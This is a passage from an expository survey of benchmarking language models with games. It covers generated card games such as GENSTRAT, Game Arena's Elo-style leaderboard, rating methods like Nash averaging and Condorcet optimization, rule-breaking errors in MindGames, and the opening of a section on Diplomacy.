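A model can also pass an invariance test by ignoring the question. *JevBench* (2026) points out that a model that gives every answer equal probability passes every such test without favoring any answer. Similarly, Mistral's choice in Leduc poker stayed the same at all 177 decision points when Kingston and colleagues reversed the options, but it also stayed the same when the cards changed. An invariance score is therefore worth reporting only where the model's action has also been shown to depend on the state.

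## Generated card games: does a ranking predict play in new games?

Textbooks print the solution to Kuhn poker, so a language model that plays it well may only have read the answer. Evaluators can avoid this by inventing games. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and program new games, then trained opponents by self-play. Reasoning models such as o1 won 31% to 36% of their games against these opponents on average, but nobody knows how close the opponents are to perfect play.

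In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated new card games and solved just over half of the ones they used. They then had the same models play other kinds of games, which directly tests whether the ranking predicts how well models play them.

### How the generator works

GENSTRAT assembles two-player, zero-sum card games from modules. Each game has a deck, private hands and a series of phases, such as betting rounds, auctions, peeks at the opponent's cards and rounds in which both players choose at once. Conditions such as "if either player holds a pair" determine which phase comes next. Kuhn and Leduc poker belong to this family. GENSTRAT also generates each game's rulebook by joining the descriptions of its modules.

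Random combinations often make bad games, so the generator plays each one 2,000 times with random moves. It rejects a game if:

- the players average more than ten moves each;
- one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner;
- more than 40% of the conditions hold almost always or almost never;
- more than 20% of the phases come up in fewer than 5% of deals;
- the rules contain a branch that play can never reach.

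Of 12,351 games, 2,000 passed. Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 of these to be as different from each other as possible.

In game 4643, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight (the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits) and puts 3 of their 10 chips in the pot. Between two rounds of betting, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Both players then draw another card, and in some deals they can swap cards later. The highest total wins, but each king loses 3 points and a pair of jacks gains 3. A king is therefore worth 13 − 3 = 10, the same as a 10, and a pair of jacks (11 + 11 + 3 = 25) beats a pair of queens (24). A model that relied on its knowledge of ordinary poker would misjudge its hand.

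### Five measures of complexity

| Measure | A game scores high if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State space | Players can face many different situations | An extra card in each hand multiplies the possible hands |
| Temporal contingency | The best action depends on hidden cards and later play | A large bet pays only if the next card makes a pair |
| Opponent dependence | The best action depends on who the opponent is | A bluff works on someone who often folds but not on someone who always calls |
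| Information | Players gain a lot by taking their own cards into account | Forgetting your hand is costly when the best hand takes the pot |
| Precision | Small departures from the best action are costly | A bid of 4 chips loses an auction that a bid of 5 would win |

Shadarevian and colleagues calculated all five from simulations with simple players, so the scores don't depend on how language models play. These players either moved at random or followed strategies from the better half of 200 drawn at random.

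Two of the measures capture less than their names suggest. To measure temporal contingency, the simulation tries each action with many combinations of hidden cards and later play. The score is the share of the variation in payoffs that arises because the differences in payoff between actions change with these conditions. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a single bet on a hidden coin gets the maximum score of 1, although it involves no planning. The measure of opponent dependence is limited by its crude simulated opponents. In a related check on whole strategies, the particular pairing of strategies explained only 0.06% of the variation in results in the median game.

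### The tournament

Nine models played each other in April and May 2026. Three newer models joined in September, and each played three to five opponents. Every match was a single deal, and the models played each deal twice with the seats swapped. They had no memory of earlier deals. The final data contain 40,412 matches, or 20,206 swapped pairs.

Unreadable answers had distorted Pechon-Elkins and Chun's benchmark, but here they made up at most 0.33% of any model's moves. Of the 50 rulebooks, 34 left out or misstated a detail. However, both players read the same text, and no model changed tier when Shadarevian and colleagues replayed 542 matches with corrected rules.

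They estimated each model's strength from chip margins:

$$y = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is what model $i$ gains minus what model $j$ gains, so if $i$ wins 3 chips from $j$, the margin is 6. The strengths of the two models are $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$, and $\varepsilon$ is luck. This is close to the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate players, but it uses chips instead of wins. The twelve strengths add up to zero, so each one is relative to the average of the models tested. GPT-6 Astra's strength of +0.72 and Llama 3.3's −2.56 predict a margin of 3.28 chips per game between them, and the actual average when they played was 3.20.

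| Model | All 50 games | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −1.07 |
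| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −4.05 |

The three tiers (the first six models, the next three and the last three) stay the same when any single game is left out. The order within the top tier is much less certain.

The gap between the best and worst models grows from 3.3 chips per game overall to 5.6 on the eight hardest games. Some of this growth comes from how Shadarevian and colleagues defined "hardest", because they weighted the five measures by how strongly each separates the models. Choosing the eight games with the highest temporal contingency, without using the models' results, still gives a gap of 5.2. Larger stakes also explain part of the growth. When the researchers divided each game's margins by the typical size of its payoffs under random play, the gap on the hardest games was 1.35 times the overall gap instead of 1.7 times.

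The models' ranking also depends on whether the score is chips or wins. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked the models by wins instead, the rank correlation with the chip ranking was only 0.77. The two rankings can differ because a player who wins 1 chip in each of nine games and loses 12 in the tenth has won 90% of the games but lost 3 chips overall. Chips are the fairer measure here, because the researchers had told the models to maximise them.

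### How close the models are to equilibrium

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games, 26 of them exactly and one with a negligible error. Ten models then played against an equilibrium strategy in all 27, taking both seats in each deal. No model came out ahead. The leading models broke even, and the three weakest lost almost a chip per deal.

The researchers also calculated the regret, in chips, of 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games, assuming both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a zero-regret action 99% of the time overall and at least 98.6% of the time in the hardest third of these games. Most of the other leading models fell to between 87% and 95% in that third.

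Because a model with zero regret can still be exploitable, Shadarevian and colleagues also gave each model the same prompt ten times at decisions where the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random. None of the models mixed its actions as the equilibrium does, and GPT-6 Astra varied its answer at only 9% of these decisions. An opponent playing a best response could gain little from this predictability, about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra and an average of 0.06 against the top tier and 0.13 against the bottom tier. These figures assume that the model follows the equilibrium everywhere else, so they leave out what an opponent could gain from its other mistakes.

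Most of the 23 unsolved games are too large to solve on one machine, and they include the games that separate the models most. The exact comparison therefore covers the easier part of the benchmark. Models in every tier made more mistakes as the solved games got harder, so the leading models are probably further from equilibrium in the unsolved games, but nobody knows by how much.

The tournament score sometimes penalizes equilibrium play. In game 4968, which has three cards, both players know who holds the queen. At equilibrium, the other player bets with the king and bluffs with the jack nine times in thirteen. GPT-6 Astra found this strategy and bluffed against Llama, which called every time. GPT-6 Astra still won 0.90 chips per game, but rarely bluffing earns more against an opponent that always calls, and most models rarely bluffed in this game. Llama's strength in the game was −1.85,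 so GPT-6 Astra's was 0.90 − 1.85 = −0.95, the second lowest of the twelve.

Evaluators can also use new games with known values without having models play them. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked people and models to predict the average result of 121 board games, most of them new, from the rules alone. In the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate the result of best play, GPT-5's prediction was within half a point of that estimate 88% of the time, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 69% for people. This score doesn't depend on a pool of opponents, but a model that can tell who should win may still not know how to win.

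### From betting games to other games

The ranking predicted results against opponents that were not language models. Three of the models wrote programs that played complete strategies for 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs without knowing the strategies. Each extra chip of tournament strength predicted 0.92 more chips of margin against the programs (95% interval 0.24 to 1.58).

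Shadarevian and colleagues next drew ten fresh games from the generator and recorded a prediction for each model before any match. Predicted and actual strength had a rank correlation of 0.96 over 440 matches (interval 0.84 to 0.99). They also tested ten generated card games without betting, and six new games built outside the betting-game generator:

- Hidden Agenda, a card game with secret objectives;
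- Market Salad, in which players draft cards from a shared market;
- Declare Race, a card game of timing and bluffing;
- a board game on hexagonal spaces, with hidden pieces and secret goals;
- a market in which two firms compete over many rounds;
- a negotiation over a contract with four issues.

The researchers decided how to analyze the six new games before the models played them. To see whether the ranking just reflects general capability, they also compared it with LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's votes between their answers. Each row of the table below covers ten models, and the last column is calculated from the researchers' published scores.

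| Test games | Sample | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking | Rank correlation with LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games | 440 matches | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Ten card games without betting | 440 matches | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Hidden Agenda | 36 pairs | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Market Salad | 36 pairs | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Declare Race | 36 pairs | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Board game | 36 pairs | 0.79 | 0.81 |
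| Market | 30 pairs | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Negotiation | 36 pairs | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| All six new games, averaged | 210 pairs | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Each model played only about seven pairs of each new game, where a pair is one deal played twice with the seats swapped. With so little data, the average over the six games is more reliable than any single row.

The planned test of general capability used the three new games that were finished when the researchers set the test plan: Hidden Agenda, Market Salad and the board game. The 50-game ranking correlated at 0.99 with average strength in these games, compared with 0.68 for LMArena. After controlling for LMArena, the correlation was 0.98 (interval 0.76 to 1.00). A later check with all six games gave 0.90, with a much wider interval (0.34 to 1.00). These results are good evidence that the betting games measure an ability that LMArena does not, and that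 this ability also helps in other games.

The evidence is weaker for the board game and the market, where the 50-game ranking did no better than LMArena. In both games, the five leading models had positive strengths and the other five had negative ones. A ranking that put the right models in each half but ordered each half at random would have an average correlation of 0.76, almost as high as the 0.79 and 0.78 in the table. Among the five leading models alone, the correlation with the 50-game ranking is −0.4 in the board game and 0.1 in the market. Five models are too few to rule out a relation, but the ranking would be little help in choosing between two leading models for a market.

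The six games are also more like the original family than you would guess from their names. The same team built all of them on the same software, and three are card games made from its existing modules. All six have two players, who read a rulebook and choose from the legal actions. None of them tests alliances, which matter in Diplomacy.

The market and the negotiation are general-sum, but the score is the difference between the two players' payoffs, so an agreement that benefits both equally adds nothing to either player's score. In the negotiation, Shadarevian and colleagues found that the 50-game ranking predicted a model's own earnings (correlation 0.82) better than the total value that the two sides created (0.54).

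A ranking may not carry over at all between less similar games. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared models' results in video games with their results on standard benchmarks. Scores in Tetris and the number puzzle 2048 correlated with those on tests of pattern recognition, while scores in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game, correlated with those on a language test.

### Predicting one particular game

A few games are usually enough to rank the models. When Shadarevian and colleagues recalculated the ranking from 12 randomly chosen games, its median correlation with the full ranking was 0.94. Predicting how a model will do in a particular game is much harder, because models have different strengths in different games.

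The researchers split the variation in strength into a part that is the same for a model in every game, called the *main effect*, and a part that depends on the combination of model and game, called the *interaction*. After they removed noise, the interaction was about a third as large as the main effect (0.34). Llama loses heavily in almost every game, which inflates the main effect. Without Llama, the ratio is 0.65, with an interval from 0.14 to 1.31, so the two may be about the same size. The other eleven models' overall strengths have a standard deviation of about 0.44 chips, and a model's strength in a single game typically differs by about 0.36 chips from what its overall strength predicts.

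Some of this variation follows a pattern. GPT-5.4, for instance, gains more in games with high temporal contingency. The rest may be sudden jumps between similar games, which Shadarevian and colleagues call *local jaggedness*. If two games have nearly the same scores on all five complexity measures, a model that wins half a chip per game in both is locally smooth, while one that wins a chip per game in one and nothing in the other is jagged. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that a system that is very good on average can still be hard to use if nobody can tell where it will fail.

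To measure local jaggedness, Shadarevian and colleagues predicted a model's strength in each game from a smooth curve fitted to the other 49, using the five complexity measures. They then took the variance of the prediction errors and subtracted the part due to luck:

$$J = \sqrt{\max(0,\ \text{variance of errors} - \text{variance due to luck})}$$

The unit is the standard deviation of a game's payoff under random play. Llama had the highest value at 0.35, followed by Qwen at 0.17, and the other ten models were at 0.12 or less. The method cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.1, so it separates Llama from the rest but does not rank the leading models.

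To predict a model's play in a new betting game, an evaluator could start from the model's overall strength, adjust it for the game's complexity scores and use $J$ as a rough guide to the remaining error. $J$ is a guide only for games like the 50 in the benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest local jaggedness, 0.00, but its rank varied across the six new games. Among the ten models that played them, it came first in the board game, third in the market game and between sixth and eighth in the three card games.

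## Game Arena: ranking models when no best score is known

When nobody knows the best play, an evaluator can have agents play each other and rank them by their results. Game Arena does this for language models. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science competitions, launched it in August 2025. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the November 2026 version, in which 39 models had played 147,015 episodes of ten games. An episode is one complete contest, such as a 100-hand match in poker.

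Five of the games are two-player board games with no hidden information: chess, checkers, Four in a Row (a version of Connect Four), Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, in which players try to gather all their pieces into one connected group. Three have hidden information: no-limit hold'em, Dark Hex, and Bargaining, in which two players divide books, hats and balls without knowing what each item is worth to the other. The last two, Word Association and Coin Game, are team games in which each team is two copies of one model. In Word Association, one partner gives a one-word clue and the other guesses which words on the board it refers to. Plomecka and colleagues list only checkers and Four in a Row as solved.

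### Turning wins into ratings

Game Arena uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\gamma_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely, counting a draw as half a win. Strengths are easier to read on the *Elo* scale, which comes from chess. The rating is $R_i = 400\log_{10}\gamma_i$, so the formula becomes

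$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

A model with ten times another's strength has a rating 400 points higher and should win 10 games in 11. The top two models, Gemini 4 Carbon (424.1) and Gemini 4 Argon (361.1), are 63 points apart, so Carbon should score about 59% against Argon (1/(1 + 10^(−63/400)) ≈ 0.59).

The predictions depend only on differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every model would leave them unchanged, so a rating of 424 does not show how close Carbon is to perfect play. An evaluator can tie the scale to something outside the pool. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test on the same platform in which language models played chess against several strength levels of Stockfish, whose ratings against other chess programs are known. Those ratings give a rough external reference, but Stockfish does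 not play perfectly either.

Plomecka and colleagues combine the ten games by dividing each result's weight by the number of results in its game, so each game has the same total weight. Poker has 29,932 results and chess has 8,838, so one chess result counts about 3.4 times as much as one poker result.

### The leaderboard and its stability

The table gives the overall ratings of the eight leading models and their places in six of the games. A dash means the model has no rating in that game.

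| Model | Overall rating | Checkers | Four in a Row | Dots and Boxes | Poker | Bargaining | Word Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1 | 1 | 39 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 11 | 2 | 5 | – | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 7 | 16 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 5 | 9 | 4 | – | 7 | 6 |
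| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 266 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 30 | – |

Carbon ranks first overall but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes. It used 46,326 tokens per turn in that game, more than twice as many as any other model. It may therefore have run into a limit instead of playing badly, but the ratings don't show which happened.

Plomecka and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard with six other rules, such as averaging each model's win rates or its ranks across games. Each rule changed the order of 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models, and no model moved more than five places. The same four models led under five of the six rules, and also when the researchers removed any one game. This is reassuring because Google runs the leaderboard, chooses the games and makes the top two models. The ratings clearly separate only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbouring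 models, so the order of close neighbours is much less certain.

The ratings also depend on the opponents and the software. GPT-5.5 led the 23 models in the first release with 310.6 points, but later fell to 283.6 without any change to the model. Eight other models played again with a new *harness*, the program that presents the game to a model and reads its moves, and gained between 21 and 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 46 to 147. The 15 models that kept their old harness moved by between −27 and +19 points over the same period, so most of the largest gains probably came from the new harness.

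The choice of matches also affects the ranking. To save money, Game Arena schedules fewer games between two models once there is more than 95% confidence about which is stronger. This cut the number of episodes by about 62% and the cost from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which all 18 models had played each other 40 times. Using 24% of the games, it put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament.

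This saving changes the models' ratings more than their order. In a simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model from the leaderboard and let the scheduler add it back. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings because the simulated scheduler gave them fewer lopsided matches than they had really played. Two models differ by an average of 235 points in a single game but only 92 points overall, because a model's lead varies from game to game. No single rating for a model fits its results in every game, so the best-fitting rating depends on which matches took place.

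### Model order in solved and unsolved games

Game Arena scores checkers and Four in a Row by results alone, as it does the other games, and does not use their solutions. An evaluator with the game records could grade every move in Four in a Row against Böck's look-up table and check whether the higher-rated models make fewer losing moves.

The published ratings can still be used to compare how models rank in solved and unsolved games. The correlations below are new calculations from those ratings, not results from the paper. They cover the 26 models rated in all ten games. Rows that combine several games use each model's average rank across those games.

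| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Checkers and Four in a Row | 0.66 |
| Both solved games and three unsolved ones (poker, Bargaining, Word Association) | 0.61 |
| Both solved games and Word Association | 0.71 |
| Both solved games and Bargaining | 0.52 |
| Both solved games and poker | 0.29 |
| Bargaining and Word Association | 0.63 |
| Poker and Word Association | 0.43 |
| Poker and Bargaining | 0.34 |

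The solved games predict how models rank in the three unsolved games combined almost as well as checkers predicts how they rank in Four in a Row, but the results differ widely among the three. The solved games predict Word Association, which involves little or no board strategy, better than they predict each other. They hardly predict poker, where the correlation is 0.29 and could easily be chance with 26 models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, ranks fourth of the 26 in Four in a Row and last in poker.

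Poker ratings are also a poor guide to ratings in the other two unsolved games, so whether a game is solved does not seem to be the main reason rankings differ between games. Noise may partly explain the poker result. Twenty of the 28 models with poker ratings are within 90 points of each other, so luck affects their order more than it does in checkers, where the ratings span 1,375 points.

### Near-equal ratings, opposite strengths

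In the first release, Claude Opus 5 had a rating of 247.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 243.3. According to the Elo formula, a match between them should be almost even. Their actual results against each other were lopsided in most games:

| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 |
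| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Sol is the better choice for negotiation, and Opus 5 is usually better for planning moves on a board, though not in chess. Plomecka and colleagues found that Opus 5 used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens as Sol in the four board games it won, while Sol used about twice as many as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining. Extra reasoning does not fully explain the results, because Opus 5 used three times as many tokens as Sol in Coin Game and only broke even.

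To describe such differences, Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 researchers to rate how much each game demands six skills, such as planning or social reasoning. They then built a profile of each model by averaging its results separately for each skill, giving more weight to the games that demand that skill more. The profiles depend on the accuracy of those ratings, and only three people knew Lines of Action or Coin Game well enough to rate them.

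### Cycles and copies

A single rating cannot describe agents that beat each other in a circle. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each agent wins half its games, so all three get the same rating. The rating formula predicts an even match for every pair, although the result of each match is certain.

Now suppose that someone enters a second copy of C, and that the two copies draw with each other. Each agent plays three opponents:

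| Agent | Results | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Beats B, loses to both Cs | 1/3 |
| B | Beats both Cs, loses to A | 2/3 |
| Each C | Beats A, loses to B, draws with the other C | 1/2 |

B now leads, although no agent has changed. The Bradley-Terry model fitted to these results puts B about 183 points above A and so predicts that B will beat A 74% of the time, when in fact A always wins.

Such cycles occur in practice. The amateurs, KataGo and its adversary formed one in Go. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes another, among two versions of AlphaGo and a rival Go program, Zen. The version that relied on a value network beat the one that relied on a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

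Balduzzi and colleagues' first remedy, *multidimensional Elo*, gives each agent two extra numbers, $x$ and $y$, and adds a term to the rating difference:

$$R_i - R_j + (x_i y_j - y_i x_j)$$

The term lets the method favour A over B, B over C and C over A at once. With it, the method picked the right favourite in all three Go pairings. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that adding copies of agents can still distort the ratings.

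Redundant games can skew a ranking, just as duplicate agents can. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that Game Arena's leaderboard weights games equally even when some are redundant. Half of its games are board games with no hidden information, so if these all test much the same skill, that skill gets half of the total weight.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' second remedy, *Nash averaging*, is meant to make copies harmless. Imagine a game in which two players each choose one of the agents, possibly at random. The payoff is the logarithm of the odds that one player's agent beats the other's. If A beats B 99% of the time, choosing A against B pays ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6, and choosing B against A pays −4.6. The game is zero-sum, so a computer can find its equilibrium. An agent's rating is its average payoff against the equilibrium mix:

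$$\text{rating}_i = \sum_j q_j \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$$

Here $q_j$ is the probability of choosing agent $j$ at equilibrium, and $p_{ij}$ is the chance that $i$ beats $j$.

With A, B and C, each agent has a probability of 1/3 and all the ratings are zero. With a second C, the two copies can divide C's third in any proportion, so there are many equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the most even one, which gives each copy 1/6. A's rating is then

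$$\tfrac{1}{3}(4.6) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-4.6) + \tfrac{1}{6}(-4.6) = 0$$

The other agents also stay at zero, so the copy has no effect.

The method can discard most of the data. If one model beats every other model more than half the time, the equilibrium is always to choose that model, and all the ratings then depend only on results against it. A similar problem arises when one player chooses an agent and the other chooses the task. Suppose X scores 90, 90 and 20 on three tasks, and Y scores 50, 50 and 21. The task player always chooses the third task, where the better agent scores only 21, so Y ranks above X because of a single point. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* calls this *adversarial task selection*.

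One objection in the same work is that an evaluator may want some tasks to count more than others, but can't give a task more weight by including it several times if copies have no effect. The Atari results in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* show how much the choice of method can matter. Human players tie with the best programs of the time under Nash averaging, and Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the programs had not yet surpassed people. Someone who cares about typical performance might reasonably prefer an average over all the games.

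### Votes and other equilibria

Another approach treats each game as a voter that ranks the models. Suppose three games rank the models A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Voting theorists call A the *Condorcet winner* because it beats each rival in a majority of games (three of five). Yet Elo puts B first, since B wins seven of its ten comparisons (two against A and five against C) and A wins only six.

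*Soft Condorcet Optimization* would put A first. It searches for ratings whose order disagrees with the votes on as few pairs as possible. The order A, B, C matches the first three games and disagrees with each of the other two on two pairs, for a total of four disagreements. The order B, A, C has five. Because this count jumps as models change places, the method replaces it with a smooth approximation and adjusts the ratings in small steps. If there is a Condorcet winner, the best solution ranks it first.

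Votes remove the need to put the scores of different games on one scale, but they also discard the size of each win, as ranking by wins did in the generated card games. In the example, B might be a better choice than A if A's two failures are disastrous. Majority votes can also form a cycle with no Condorcet winner.

Nash averaging relies on a two-player zero-sum equilibrium, so it doesn't directly cover games with more players or general-sum payoffs. *Payoff ratings* (2022) uses equilibria to rate strategies in such games. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), that approach does not guarantee that adding copies of a strategy leaves the ratings unchanged, and the paper proposes a method meant to restore that guarantee. A general-sum game can have several equilibria, so an evaluator also has to justify which one the ratings use.

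In games with several players and roles, the evaluator must also separate a model's skill from the role it was assigned. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues faced this problem in Werewolf, an eight-player game in which two secret werewolves try to outlast the villagers. They used a game-theoretic method to estimate each model's contribution in each role from about 31,000 games.

### Testing the methods on a known ranking

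In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared ranking methods on artificial data for which they knew the true ranking. They drew a true ranking of eight agents, then drew a ranking for each of 50 tasks with probability proportional to $\phi^d$, where $d$ is the number of pairs of agents ordered differently from the true ranking. With $\phi = 0.3$, a ranking with one such pair is 0.3 times as likely as the true ranking, and one with two is 0.09 times as likely. The agents' scores on each task followed that task's ranking, with random noise added.

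In each of 10,000 rounds, a method chose a task and two agents, received their scores and updated its ranking. Lanctot and colleagues call this *active evaluation*, because the method decides which data to collect. Most of the methods, including Elo, chose at random. The researchers averaged each method's error over all the rounds, so a method did well if it found a good ranking quickly.

They also used real results from eight Atari players, including a human expert and a program that moved at random, on 57 games. No true ranking of these players exists, so they compared against the ranking that disagreed least with the rankings in the 57 games. The table gives the average error in ranking all eight players, where 0 is perfect and 1 means every pair is in the wrong order.

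| Method | Artificial data ($\phi = 0.3$) | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.002 | 0.260 |
| Elo | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Nash averaging | 0.088 | 0.106 |

Elo did well in both tests. Average score was the best of these four methods in the first test and the worst in the second, even after the researchers put the Atari scores on a common scale. Nash averaging did badly in both, and Lanctot and colleagues think adversarial task selection is the likely cause. The Atari figure for Nash averaging comes from a version that updates after each result.

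These tests favour some of the methods. All the artificial task rankings are noisy versions of one true order, so the data contain no built-in cycle like that of A, B and C, and no added copies. Elo's known flaws therefore had little chance to matter. The Atari reference ranking minimises disagreements between pairs, which is almost exactly what Soft Condorcet Optimization is designed to do, so its lead there is unsurprising. The results are good evidence that Elo works well despite noise when the agents have one underlying order. They don't show whether a given set of agents has such an order, but an evaluator can check by comparing Elo's prediction for each pair with the pair's actual results.

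### When opponents' errors decide the games

In all these methods, a win counts as evidence of better play, but an agent can also win because its opponent breaks the rules. Suppose two agents play equally well, except that one forfeits 40% of its games by making illegal moves. The other wins those games and half of the rest, or 70% in total. Its rating will be about 147 points higher.

This happened on a large scale in MindGames, a competition held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, report that 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games: Colonel Blotto (dividing troops among battlefields), a three-player repeated prisoner's dilemma, Codenames and Secret Mafia. Secret Mafia is a six-player relative of Werewolf. The organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system that handles teams and tracks how uncertain each rating is. The share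 of games with at least one error in the final stage varied widely:

| Game | Games with an error | What happened after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | The program replaced an invalid move with cooperation |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | One retry, then the game ended |
| Codenames | 38.6% | The game ended at once |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | The program corrected some errors, and others ended the game after one retry |

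In the prisoner's dilemma, the program filled in legal moves, as the parser did for Kimi K2, so the zero does not mean that the agents always gave valid answers.

In Codenames, the top-ranked small-model agent played 69 games. Its own errors ended four and opponents' errors ended 34, which left 31 decided by play. Errors distorted the results more in Secret Mafia, where only one of the leading small-model agent's 130 games was free of them. The agent made errors in 4 games and its opponents made them in 129, and 61 games ended because of an opponent's error. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, which left little time for deception or deduction. The organisers conclude that the Secret Mafia standings mostly reflect which agents survived other agents' failures.

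A possible rule of thumb for other competitions is that the ranking reflects robustness to opponents' failures more than strategy if more than about 30% of games contain an error and games with fatal errors typically end before half their normal length. These thresholds come from four games in one competition, so they are only a rough guide. It would be more informative to report, beside each rating, how many games had no errors, how many the agent lost through its own errors, and how many it won through an opponent's.

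Following the rules is part of playing well. In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' chess test, a model lost if it failed to give a legal move in four attempts, and the prompt did not list the legal moves. This setup is fair for measuring whether a model can play chess unaided, but an evaluator who wants to measure planning should count those losses separately.

*MINDGAMES* provides a fixed set of opponents for testing future agents. In most of the games, these opponents rarely break the rules. A new agent plays 198 games against them, and only its own rating changes, so agents tested in different years face the same pool. The pool has three agents for the first three games and four for Secret Mafia, all from the division for models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. Much stronger agents may all beat this pool so consistently that the stronger agents' scores hardly differ.

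## Diplomacy: seven players, negotiation and no known best play

Diplomacy has seven players, whereas each of the ten games on Game Arena's leaderboard has two sides. The players compete for control of Europe on the eve of the First World War, and each needs help from rivals to make progress. Every player controls one country and starts with three or four units (armies and fleets). Of the map's 75 provinces, 34 contain a *supply center*. Players can keep one unit for each center they hold, and the first to hold 18 centers wins.

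Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so support decides most fights. If France and Germany each send one army into Burgundy, neither gets in. If a second French army, in Marseille, supports the move, France takes Burgundy by two to one, unless Italy cancels the support by attacking Marseille. Players can promise each other support, but the rules do not enforce the promises.

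In the full game, players negotiate in private before they write their orders. Many researchers study the *no-press* version, which has no messages, so players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

### Why nobody knows the best play

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives an average of 26 legal orders per unit, so the 22 units on the board at the start have about 26²² ≈ 10³¹ combinations of orders. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives a range of 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ combinations per turn and estimates the whole game tree at 10⁹⁰⁰, compared with 10¹²³ for chess.

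No-limit hold'em and Diplomacy are both too large to solve, but equilibrium play in hold'em guarantees an average of at least zero. In Diplomacy, the players' scores add up to 100%, so seven identical agents average 1/7, or 14.3%, if chance decides who plays which country. However, no strategy is known to guarantee 14.3%, because six opponents can agree to attack the seventh player.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

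Experienced players often agree to a draw, because the others unite against anyone who gets close to 18 centers. *Draw-size scoring* divides the point equally among the survivors. *Sum-of-squares scoring* gives a player with $C_i$ centers

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

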